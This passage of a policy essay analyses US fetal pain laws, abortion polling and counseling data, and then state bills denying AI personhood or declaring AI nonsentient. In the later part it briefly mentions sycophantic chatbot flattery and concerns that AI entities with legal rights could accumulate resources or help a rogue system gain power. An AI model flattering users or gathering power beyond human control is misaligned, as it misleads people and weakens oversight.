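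In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Court struck down Texas rules for abortion clinics after a trial produced evidence that they did little for women's health. It rejected the view that legislators alone should resolve medical uncertainty. *Dobbs* ended that kind of review for abortion under the federal Constitution and applied the rational basis test instead. Under that test, as the Court had explained in a 1993 case about cable television, legislators may rely on rational speculation without any evidence, and opponents cannot use a trial to challenge their reasons.

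Older precedents leave courts a little more room to question legislative findings. In a 1924 case about an emergency rent law in Washington, D.C., Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court need not ignore "an obvious mistake" when a law's validity depends on the truth of what legislators declared. If the emergency ended, so would the justification for the law. This principle could apply to a disputed scientific finding that later research disproved, but only if the law had no other justification.

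Kleinfeld's approach seems the most sensible for claims about pain. He accepted for argument's sake that the legislators might be right, then asked whether a ban was the appropriate response to the danger they described. This lets a judge avoid resolving a dispute among neuroscientists and leaves legislators free to act on a minority view. But it also leaves false findings in the law, and it requires a constitutional right strong enough for judges to demand a close fit between a law and its purpose. *Dobbs* removed that right for abortion. Mississippi's limit would now survive even if the state admitted that no fetus feels pain at 15 weeks, because protecting prenatal life is also a legitimate interest.

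## Polls, party alignment and medical practice

Judges rarely tested what legislatures had declared about fetal pain, but the declarations could still have changed how Americans vote, what they believe or what doctors do. Most of the public's polarization came before the laws, which is evidence against the common claim that legislators caused it by writing a disputed view of sentience into law.

### How the parties divided

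Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, tested issue evolution, a theory from research on how Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on race in the mid-twentieth century. According to the theory, politicians in each party gradually become more united on an issue, voters slowly notice, and some change party to match their views.

Adams calculated what share of each party's votes favored abortion rights, using 176 abortion votes in the House and Senate from 1973 to 1994. In the 1970s the parties were only moderately divided, and Senate Republicans split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. The parties moved apart from 1979. By 1994 over 80 percent of Democrats were voting for abortion rights and about the same share of Republicans were voting against them. Hardly any members had switched sides, so Adams thinks the parties changed mainly as new members replaced old ones.

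To measure public opinion, he used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey that covered roughly 30,000 people over those years. Interviewers asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in six situations, such as after a rape or when her family was too poor for another child. Until the late 1980s, Republican voters were on average more supportive of legal abortion than Democratic voters, the reverse of the pattern in Congress.

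Adams then grouped respondents by whether they approved of abortion in all six situations, three to five, or fewer than three. The table shows the Democrats' lead over the Republicans in party identification within each group, in percentage points.

| Approved of legal abortion in | 1972 | 1976 | 1980 | 1984 | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three situations | 35 | 27 | 16 | 17 | −3 | −18 |
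| Three to five situations | 29 | 21 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All six situations | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 16 |

Opponents of abortion moved the most, from strongly Democratic to leaning Republican, while the firmest supporters of abortion ended about where they began. The survey did not run in 1992, and Adams interpolated the missing years, but the direction was already clear by 1988.

Adams argues that politicians led and voters followed. Democratic voters were then less supportive of abortion rights than Republican voters, yet Democrats in Congress became more supportive, the opposite of what they would have done if they had been following their voters. Year-to-year changes in the two gaps were also correlated, at 0.40. But with only about twenty yearly observations, he could not run the usual statistical tests of which came first. The survey also sampled different people each year, so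 he could not distinguish people who changed party from people who changed their minds about abortion. He thinks changes of party are the more likely explanation because overall opinion on abortion had barely moved since 1972.

Legislators passed the first state disclosure laws on fetal pain in 2005 and the first pain-capable ban in 2010. These laws cannot have caused the partisan split on abortion, because by 2005 the parties in Congress had been moving apart on the issue for a quarter of a century, and their voters had swapped positions on it in the late 1980s.

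Fetal pain laws could have widened the gap between the parties on abortion. Hout, Perrett and Cowan (2022), in *Stasis and Sorting of Americans' Abortion Opinions*, used General Social Survey data through 2021 to compare liberals with conservatives instead of the two parties. On a six-point scale, conservatives' average support for legal abortion fell from 3.8 in 1974 to 2.7 in 2004, then levelled off. Liberals' average support, which had been 4.7, then rose. Only the liberals' rise overlaps with the fetal pain laws. It may be partly a reaction to them, but states passed many other abortion restrictions in the same years, and nobody appears to have separated the effects.

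According to *Deceptively Stable?*, another analysis of the survey, almost the same percentage of Americans supported legal abortion in the twenty-first century as in the 1970s. Dolan (2024) explains in a summary of the work that shifts among partisan, religious and demographic groups had balanced out. In September 2015, four months after the House passed a national pain-capable ban for the second time, MPR News' *Despite constant debate, Americans' abortion opinions rarely change* (2015) found no public shift against abortion rights.

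The split may also have older causes. In *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, O'Brian (2020) argues that the parties divided easily over abortion in the 1980s and 1990s because their voters had already divided over civil rights in the 1960s. He gives the same explanation for gun control, which suggests that parties can polarize over an issue that involves no claim about who can feel pain.

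Jesse Helms's Human Life Bill and Ronald Reagan's 1984 remarks on fetal pain came while opponents of abortion were leaving the Democratic Party, and may have led some to leave sooner. Adams counts politicians' speeches among the signals that voters respond to, although he measured only roll-call votes. But Congress had begun to divide before either the bill or the remarks, and Republican senators led both the campaign for Helms's bill and the opposition to it. The state laws of 2005 and later look more like a product of polarization than a cause, since a party united against abortion could pass them more easily.

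### What polls can show about pain

Answers to questions about abortion depend heavily on the stage of pregnancy. *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate* (Cassese, Ondercin and Randall, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of Americans support legal abortion in many or all circumstances, but many of the same people want a limit on how late it is allowed. In a July 2013 Washington Post-ABC poll, 55 percent preferred a limit of 20 weeks, 27 percent preferred 24 weeks, and another 10 percent volunteered that they would ban abortion entirely or set an earlier limit (*New Wave of Fetal-Pain Abortion Bans Faces Court Scrutiny*, Christianity Today, 2013).

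Most of the bans in the news that summer counted weeks from fertilization, so the two limits were probably only two weeks apart, which few respondents would have known. People can also prefer the earlier limit for many reasons without accepting the claim about pain.

Slate (2013) argued that sponsors of the national ban based their limit on polls instead of science. The first poster displayed at a press conference for the bill showed that 64 percent of Americans thought abortion should not be permitted in the second trimester. Slate also pointed out that the ban would stop few abortions. Slightly more than 7,000 a year took place at or after 21 weeks of gestation, compared with 20,000 between 16 and 20 weeks. The poster shows that sponsors valued public support, but it doesn't explain why they chose that week. Majority opposition to second-trimester abortion would also have been consistent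 with a much earlier limit, and Nebraska had already set its limit at 20 weeks after fertilization in 2010.

Polling also influenced the 15-week limits that followed. Patrick Brown of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, told The 19th (2023) that choosing a limit was "trial and error" and that "people like round numbers". He added that many polls favorable to 15 weeks predated the end of *Roe*, when such a ban was only theoretical. A six-week limit polled far worse, with majorities of every political affiliation disapproving. SBA Pro-Life America, the anti-abortion group formerly called the Susan B. Anthony List, cited both fetal pain and political considerations in supporting a 15-week limit.

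The same group had tested the pain argument on voters in 2021. Catholic News Agency's *Pro-life group says new poll demonstrates support for 15-week abortion ban* reports that a majority of likely voters were "more likely" to support restrictions after 15 weeks after being told that a fetus of that age can feel pain, has a beating heart and moves. For the pain claim alone, the figure was 55 percent. Campaigns use such questions to choose their messages, but the answers are poor evidence of persuasion, because a voter who already supports the limit can truthfully answer "more likely" and the poll had no comparison group that was not given the claim. The pollsters also presented the claim as fact, although most specialists think pain at 15 weeks is unlikely or impossible.

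An online Texas poll of 1,200 people shows how unstable such answers can be. In it, 39 percent wanted abortion to always be available, but the Dallas Observer noticed that some of them also backed a fairly early ban that pollsters had described in terms of fetal pain. The mention of pain may have moved them, or they may not have been thinking about later abortions when they answered "always".

*Examining the Relationship Between Perceptions of Pregnancy and Fetal Development Timing* (2024), based on a representative sample of 739 American adults, found a link between when people think a fetus begins to feel pain and whether they support a six-week ban. The strength of the link depended on how people described their own position on abortion. Beliefs about pain may influence support for a ban, or opponents of abortion may be readier to believe in early pain. Both may be true, and a survey taken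 at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could isolate the effect of mentioning fetal pain by randomly assigning people to questions that are identical except for that mention. No good published experiment of this kind seems to exist. *A survey experiment on post-Dobbs abortion bans* found that Americans hardly distinguish between six-week and 12-week bans but do respond to how a ban is framed, though it did not test fetal pain on its own. Other researchers gave 2,442 adults the General Social Survey's abortion questions with a gestational age or a marker of development added, such as a heartbeat, fetal pain or viability. Support for abortion in cases of rape, danger to the woman's health or a fetal defect, normally 65 to 81 percent, fell to as low as 25 to 32 percent. But those figures combine the effect of mentioning pain with the effect of saying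 that the pregnancy is advanced, and the second effect might account for most of the drop.

Adams gives reason to expect a small effect. When researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly in the 1970s, individuals' opinions on abortion were unusually stable. He thinks expert testimony rarely changes these opinions because people treat abortion as a moral issue, not a technical one. If he is right, legislators who cite research on fetal pain mostly reassure voters who already agree with them.

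### Abortions late enough for the laws to apply

According to figures the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects from the states, 93.5 percent of abortions in 2021 took place by 13 weeks of gestation, 5.7 percent at 14 to 20 weeks, and 0.9 percent at 21 weeks or later. KFF, a health policy research organization, calculates from the same data that 96 percent took place by 15 weeks. A 15-week limit therefore applies to several times as many abortions as the pain-capable bans did.

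These percentages are based on incomplete data because states report voluntarily. Contemporary OB/GYN's *CDC reports decreasing abortion rates from 2013 to 2022* lists California, Maryland, New Hampshire and New Jersey as missing from the 2022 data. The Lozier Institute notes that Florida counts from fertilization and that the CDC does not convert its figures. Correcting for this makes the share at 21 weeks or later about 1 percent, so the error from Florida's figures is small.

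The 21-week cutoff in the data is a bigger problem for judging the laws, because most of the pain-capable bans begin a week later. KFF's *Abortions Later in Pregnancy in a Post-Dobbs Era* calls the cutoff largely arbitrary, a result of how the CDC collects its data. Minnesota is useful because it publishes a count for each week and, as MinnPost (2023) notes, does not limit abortion by fetal age. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Induced Abortions in Minnesota* (2022) records 10,136 abortions in 2021, 160 of them at 21 weeks or later. Of those 160, 56 took place at 21 weeks, before a ban like Nebraska's would apply. The other 104 are about 1 percent of the abortions with a known gestational age. If other states resembled Minnesota, a pain-capable ban would have affected about 1 percent of abortions, and fewer after exceptions.

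### What patients read

Disclosure laws reach far more women than the bans do, because states hand out booklets on fetal development to patients at every stage of pregnancy. The Guttmacher Institute's *State Mandated Abortion Counseling Materials Often Medically Inaccurate, Biased* (2006) concluded that these materials were often wrong or out of date. Guttmacher supports abortion rights, so an academic check was valuable. For *Informed or Misinformed Consent?* (2016), Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues collected the booklets of 23 states and had experts in anatomy assess the statements about embryos and fetuses.

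The experts judged 31 percent of the statements medically inaccurate. Errors were most common in statements about the first trimester, when most abortions take place, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The rate exceeded 40 percent in Michigan, Kansas and North Carolina. Refinery29 (2016) reports that the most common error in those three states was implying that the fetus grows fingers and limbs, breathes, cries or feels pain earlier than it does.

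The study's 31 percent error rate covers all claims about development, not just those about pain. It also counts only statements the experts could evaluate, as PhillyVoice notes, and they may have set aside some disputed claims. States with pain disclosure laws did not necessarily do worse. Quartz's *A third of US state abortion materials are completely misleading women* puts Georgia, whose legislators dictated a passage on fetal pain in 2005, among the three most accurate states, with error rates of 18 percent or less. Minnesota, another early adopter, had an error rate of about one-fifth, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Fix inaccurate abortion info*.

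In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed mandatory counseling as long as the information was "truthful and not misleading". Nearly a third of the statements that experts could check did not meet that standard, and patients received them as official medical information.

Few patients may have read state informed-consent materials closely. Minnesota's clinics filed 9,884 reports on informed consent in 2021, and only 321 patients took a printed copy of the state's materials, though others could read them online. The clinics knew of one patient among the 321 who then decided against abortion, and 13 among the rest. They did not know the outcome for about 15 percent of each group. These figures show no sign that the booklet changed decisions, but too few patients took it for a small effect to be detectable.

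Researchers at one American clinic found that 94 percent of patients were sure of their decision before counseling. Americans United for Life (2012) objected that a study of one clinic in an unnamed state proves little. The group is right that a survey taken before counseling cannot show what counseling does.

### How often a fetus received anesthesia

The disclosure laws were meant to lead some women to accept pain relief for the fetus, but the records barely show whether they did. On Minnesota's consent form, a doctor ticks one box to confirm having given four kinds of information, including advice on fetal anesthesia, which is required after 20 weeks. The state recorded 9,880 conversations about medical risks in 2021, but not how many of them covered fetal pain or how many women accepted a drug.

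Oklahoma keeps better records. A 2006 law, *Use of anesthetic or analgesic to eliminate or alleviate pain* (Oklahoma Statutes, 2023), requires doctors to tell patients at 20 weeks of gestation or later whether a drug would relieve pain in the fetus, and to give it if the patient consents. The state must also publish how many fetuses received anesthesia each year (Oklahoma Statutes, 2023). The table uses the Charlotte Lozier Institute's summaries of those reports from its *Abortion Reporting* series.

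| Year | Abortions in Oklahoma | Fetuses given anesthesia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,014 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 4,995 | 34 | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 3,797 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | not given | 8 | 0.1% |

Oklahoma had few abortions late enough for the rule to apply, so the low numbers do not mean that most women refused. The Oklahoma State Department of Health's *Abortion Surveillance in Oklahoma, 2002-2015* puts only 3 percent of abortions at 16 weeks or later. In 2019, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute, 16 abortions took place at 21 weeks and none after that. Doctors anesthetized 34 fetuses that year, so at least 18 of them were younger than 21 weeks or of unrecorded age. Some may have been at 20 weeks, when the law applies, and doctors may have anesthetized some for other reasons. The institute notes that the 2020 report does not indicate whether the doctors were trying to prevent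 pain.

Over the four years, 66 fetuses received the drug. An acceptance rate cannot be calculated from these counts because they do not include the number of women whom doctors told about the drug.

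## The bills that declare AI nonsentient or not a person

An AI exclusion bill denies AI systems legal personhood, declares them nonsentient, or does both. Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay that opposes them. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws that deny AI systems personhood. No state has yet declared AI nonsentient by law, though legislators in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin have introduced bills to do so.

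### Orangutans, lakes and robots

Idaho's law was the first, and it had little to do with AI. Representative Tammy Nichols, a Republican, introduced it in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, mainly to head off a movement seeking legal rights for animals, rivers and forests. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the hearings in Idaho and Utah. Liebman, a law professor who runs an animal justice program, objects to both laws but quotes their sponsors at length.

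Nichols's first draft barred personhood for "animals" and "inanimate objects", which, read literally, covered human beings and perhaps corporations. Six days after the first hearing, she returned with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected the status of corporations and municipalities. When a colleague asked for examples of harm, she described an orangutan that had brought its personhood from another country to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots would receive workers' rights. Liebman calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal. Nichols acknowledged that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

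Senator Michelle Stennett asked why a corporation could be a person if no other nonhuman could. Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations, though she could have answered that corporate personhood is useful and AI personhood would not be. The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a similar prohibition, and its list included corporations. Legislators then replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for the state code. Liebman does not count it with the Idaho and Utah laws because it only governs how judges read a word in other statutes, but most sources that count four state bans include it.

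Utah's 2024 law is the most tightly drafted of the early ones. It bars any governmental entity, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in eleven categories, among them AI, bodies of water, weather, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals. It defines legal personhood to include the rights and duties of entities such as companies, so AI cannot have even the kind of legal status a company has. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent. He told a committee that he "honestly just laughed" at first, but after reading more he concluded that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. The residents who spoke against the bill mostly wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6.

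In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing among other things that it breached the separation of powers in the state constitution. A trial judge dismissed the case that May because the court could not properly decide it, so no court has ruled on the constitutional argument. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a 2026 article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, director of The Harder Problem, still describes the suit as pending. That would be correct if the group had appealed, but Liebman's article, published in April 2026, mentions only the dismissal.

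Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri soon copied Utah's text. Rost found the same eleven categories and definitions in their bills. The Washington sponsor, Representative Hunter Abell, was responding to voters in Everett, who had just given the Snohomish River legal rights. He called the movement for such rights "a radical, anti-development agenda", and his bill covered AI only because AI was on Utah's list.

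### Ohio House Bill 469

Bills written since 2025 focus on AI itself. The best-known is an Ohio bill with twelve short sections, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced in late 2025.

After declaring AI nonsentient, the bill adds that AI systems must not "be considered" to have consciousness, self-awareness or "similar traits of living beings". It doesn't specify who is bound by this. Presumably judges and state agencies are, but read literally, the rule might also cover a professor at a state university. Utah's drafters avoided this ambiguity by naming the bodies they meant to bind. Claggett's bill also defines "emergent properties", the unplanned behaviors of an AI system, but never uses the term.

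The ban on marriage to an AI system also covers domestic partnerships and unions between two AI systems. An AI Frontiers essay notes that no jurisdiction allows such marriages now, and suggests a narrower law that would ban marriages between humans and AI and refuse to recognize any performed elsewhere.

Ohio's proposed ban on AI serving as company directors, officers or managers could matter sooner. AI Frontiers points out that the four enacted laws leave open whether AI agents could run a company, which is a legal person, even though they are not legal persons themselves. Ohio's bill would rule this out.

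The property section bars AI systems from owning anything, including intellectual property and bank accounts. Whatever an AI system generates or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". When a shop uses a chatbot that a software company built, the developer and the deployer are different parties, and the bill does not rank their claims.

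Most of the remaining sections concern liability:

- The owner or user who directed an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes, whether they used it as intended or misused it.
- Developers and manufacturers may be liable when a defect causes the harm, but not merely because someone misused the system.
- Nobody can hold an AI system itself liable.
- Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and must promptly report incidents involving death, serious injury or major property damage.
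- Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself excuse its owner or developer.

The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot would therefore be both owner and developer, and it is unclear whether the rules for owners or for developers would apply when a customer misuses it.

Neither the bill's prohibitions nor these liability rules depend on the declaration about sentience, so Claggett could delete the declaration and keep the rest.

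Some supporters of exclusion dislike that sentence too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) calls the bill "directionally sound" and praises its reliance on product liability. But Ehrett, a lawyer who worked for Senator Josh Hawley, thinks its definition of AI covers nearly all computing "from calculators on up". He also argues that forbidding people to regard AI as conscious, or to marry it, implies that there might be some reason to, whereas legislators have never needed to declare that hammers are not persons. He wants legislators to call AI a tool and apply product law to it.

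### The Missouri versions

Missouri's legislators had a very similar bill before Ohio's did. The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary of Representative Amato's 2025 *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* lists the same prohibitions in the same order, from personhood to marriage, corporate office and property. It also includes the same rule about systems labelled "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked". Two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen those three phrases independently. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post summarizing a longer study of these bills, reports that many of them share nearly verbatim text and that there is ample evidence of coordination between states.

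The versions differ on when a parent company is liable for harm its subsidiary causes. The parent is usually not liable unless a court agrees to "pierce the corporate veil". Amato's bill allowed courts to do this in three situations, such as when a company had deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Claggett's bill allows courts to pierce the veil only if the injured person proves one of the same three situations.

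A Missouri House committee went further in 2026. Its substitute bill, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, dropped the rules on parent companies. It protected developers and deployers from criminal liability and punitive damages, even for gross negligence, if they had followed a federal framework for managing AI risk. Victims could still sue for compensation. One clause provides that wrongdoing "by the developer" shall not make the developer liable, which must be a drafting error. The committee kept the substance of the sentence on sentience, but it turned a bill presented as a way to hold companies responsible into one that shielded them.

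### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

The table lists the main measures by their last recorded outcome, with House votes before Senate votes.

| State | Measure | Declares AI nonsentient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 (2022) | No | Law, 50–17 and 30–5 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 (2023) | No | Law |
| Utah | HB 249 (2024) | No | Law, 58–11 and 19–6 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 (2026) | No | Law, 93–2 and 26–6 |
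| Oklahoma | HB 3546 (2026) | No | Passed the House 94–2, then stalled |
| Washington, South Carolina | Bills using Utah's list | No | Not enacted |
| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025), HBs 1746 and 1769 (2026) | Yes | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 (2026) | Yes | Not enacted |
| Ohio | HB 469 (2025) | Yes | In committee |

As introduced, Tennessee's bill defined "life" and "natural person" and excluded AI from both, according to Legilist's *SB 837*. On April 6, 2026, the Senate replaced these provisions with a rule that "person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, gives the final votes and lists the law as Public Chapter 781. A tracker by the law firm Orrick still describes the law as covering "life" and "natural person", which fits the original bill better than the enacted one.

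In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard's bill passed the House on March 23, 2026, with a Democrat, Amanda Clinton, among its cosponsors (PRIA's *HB 3546*). Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after April 21, when the bill was placed on the Senate's General Order, the list of bills awaiting a floor vote. In September, AI Frontiers did not count Oklahoma among the states that had enacted such laws, so the bill apparently died in the Senate. Rost called it an "AI consciousness bill", but Maynard's descriptions of it mention only personhood.

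Claggett is holding up the Ohio bills. He chairs the House committee considering eight AI bills, including one to prevent AI marriage that is presumably his own. In November 2026 he said none was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. He wanted "really good law" that would not need immediate amendment. Legislators had until mid-December to act. Christine Cockley, a Democrat whose bill would penalize developers of chatbots that encourage self-harm, blamed the delay on tech money in politics.

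Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky, announced in September 2026 that she would introduce a bill for the 2027 session to confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Her main concern is that people should not escape responsibility for a crime because they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

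Congress does not seem to have a comparable bill. Claggett told NPR that he hopes enough states will act to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide (Kaste, in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). President Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation of AI does not address personhood, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

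### What the sponsors said

Sponsors of the recent bills most often cite liability. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He worried that a company might blame the AI in a self-driving car for a crash. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he said his bill would stop people from using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability". The crash example was hypothetical, and American courts do not currently let a company transfer its liability to software.

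Maynard also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems are sentient. An earlier press release, the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), appealed to human dignity and the Declaration of Independence. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the Tennessee sponsors, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, cited AI candidates on ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions. Their law does not directly address any of these, though it might keep an AI system out of a role that state law reserves for a "person". Families of people who died could already sue the company.

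Missouri Senator Mike Moon, whose bill would declare AI nonsentient, said his concern came from trying an AI companion called Pi. "It never told me that I was wrong," he said, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*. Flattery is a real problem with chatbots, but declaring them nonsentient would not stop it.

Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings bear God's image. He has said that AI will be nonsentient "forever and always", and that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". The doctrine may explain why only humans should have certain rights, but it doesn't show that only humans can feel. A donkey can feel pain whether or not it talks, so the comparison supports his ban on personhood but undermines his declaration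 about sentience.

Some critics suspect a link with fetal personhood laws. No one appears to have published a name-by-name comparison of the two groups of sponsors, so it is unknown whether the same legislators introduced both kinds of bill. There is some overlap between states. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article, notes that Idaho and Utah both have statutes suggesting, on genetic grounds, that embryos are people. Tennessee's original AI bill defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, much as fetal personhood measures do. The definition did not mention stages of development, and the Senate removed it.

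Liebman finds that the Idaho and Utah sponsors shared a conservative political and religious outlook, though he did not study fetal personhood bills. The overlap may only reflect Republican control of these legislatures. Clinton's support in Oklahoma and Camuel's proposal in Kentucky show that a Democrat can want to exclude AI for reasons unrelated to abortion.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that the bills have drawn little input from experts on AI or consciousness and virtually no organized opposition. The AI Frontiers essay says much the same, but in the same terms and with the same count of states, so it is probably not independent evidence. The Missouri Senate hearing on Moon's bill fits this account. A clinical psychologist supported the bill because she had seen people rely on AI for friendship and advice, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it because vague definitions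 might invite lawsuits. KBIA does not report either of them defending or objecting to the claim about sentience. In 1981, by contrast, Senator East's subcommittee heard from geneticists before declaring when life begins.

### The case for exclusion

The economic argument for refusing AI personhood is stronger than most sponsors suggest. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats personhood as a form of limited liability. An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among thousands of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital would not help much, because even a few entities would preserve most of the owner's protection from liability. Many entities would also run on the same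 model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. This is a good reason not to give AI systems corporate status on ordinary terms. It doesn't rule out a status with strict conditions, and Zucca aims to work out when personhood would be compatible with proper care.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that juridical personhood for AI is a more immediate danger than natural personhood, because Delaware is considering a company-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. They warn that rights to hold property and make contracts would let such entities accumulate resources, and that each right granted would make the next harder to refuse until humans lost control. They recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that owners register their systems, and that the systems' decisions be readable by humans in court.

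Hoel and Aguirre argue that to be a natural person, an AI system would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strong good and bad feelings. They doubt that current systems are conscious, given their architecture. They say even a conscious system would not be the right kind of subject, because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. That is a plausible objection to giving an AI system a vote, since nobody could say how many voters there were. It is a weaker objection to protecting one from suffering, because pain can be bad for whatever feels it without belonging to a lasting personality.

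Hoel and Aguirre propose that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, but they do not claim to know that AI could never be conscious. Aguirre's employer, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, takes a similar position. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes the institute's principle that AI must not receive legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The second part would be pointless if AI were nonsentient by nature, as Claggett believes. The arguments of Hoel, Aguirre and the institute therefore support laws like Idaho's and Utah's much better than the sentence in Ohio's bill.

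Excluding AI from personhood also seems to be popular. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute opposes AI personhood and had reason to pick a favorable poll, but the margin is wide.

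Ehrett predicts four effects of recognizing AI personhood. Companies would find it easier to avoid liability, AI developers would gain political power, more people would choose AI partners over human ones, and attitudes toward people with intellectual disabilities would harden. In the last and most original prediction, he argues that if a machine gains personhood through its cognitive ability, people may start to see humans with less of that ability as less than full persons. Like Justice Alito's similar objection in *Dobbs*, this argument is strong against tests of intelligence but much weaker against a test of sentience.

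His main legal example does not fit the bills. After a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots died by suicide, his parents sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment protects speech regardless of its source. The judge did not accept this argument at that stage. But the company was defending its own product, and its constitutional argument did not require the chatbot to be a person, so a state law that says AI is not a person would leave that defense available.

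### The case against exclusion

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* regards personhood as a hard policy question that legislators should leave open for now. It considers the declaration about consciousness a mistake, because legislators cannot settle a scientific and philosophical dispute by voting. A sponsor could answer that the declaration is only a rule for legal purposes, much like the legal definitions of death and intoxication. Rost replies that those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement, which does not exist about AI.

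The post also argues that exclusion would do little for the sponsors' own goals, because a child's attachment to a chatbot does not depend on the chatbot's legal status, and declaring that AI cannot be liable does not clarify which human should pay. The second point holds for Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, whose laws contain no rule on who pays. It is less fair to Ohio's bill, which assigns responsibility, though not very clearly.

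New Jersey's legislators have a more direct approach. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. This bill also comes from model legislation, in this case published openly by three consumer and privacy groups. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that states are confused about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, that the liability rules for the two differ greatly, and that settling the question would help everyone. He also thought it would be "silly" to make a program a legal person. New Jersey's bill would be more useful than an exclusion law to a legislator who agrees with both points.

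A more ambitious objection is that some legal rights for AI could make people safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and bring tort claims (suits for injury). Humans and AI systems could then make small, repeated deals that benefit both sides, which would give each side something to lose by attacking the other. AI Frontiers adds that a court could punish an AI agent by cutting off its computing power, which might deter an agent with its own goals whether or not it was conscious. A ban like Utah's would prevent anyone from trying either idea.

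These proposals assume that AI agents will respond to incentives roughly as people and firms do. AI Frontiers admits that testing this assumption will take much more work, and that legal rights might help a rogue system accumulate power. Its suggestion that voting might teach AI agents civic norms is hard to take seriously, since a company could create as many voters as it liked. A sensible law would ban AI voting now, a narrower alternative that AI Frontiers also offers, and leave room for limited experiments with contracts and property. Hoel and Aguirre would object that these limits would not hold. They may be right, but legislators have limited corporate rights for centuries, and companies still cannot vote.

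Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, sees a gap in the law when an AI agent does something its user never authorized. Courts may have to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as they do when employees break company rules to commit a crime. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum says legislators could create limited-purpose AI persons that can sue and hold shares, but he would not hold today's models criminally liable. Strict product liability covers much of this gap without creating a new kind of person, but it works less well when nobody can identify the company behind an agent or when the company has no money.

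Exclusion laws have little immediate effect, because no American court has recognized an AI system as a person. They mainly keep judges from extending personhood to AI case by case, which supporters see as their purpose. Liebman thinks judges should keep this power, partly because the Idaho and Utah legislators relied on false stories about what was happening elsewhere. But leaving such questions to courts has risks too, as when Alabama clinics paused IVF after the *LePage* ruling.

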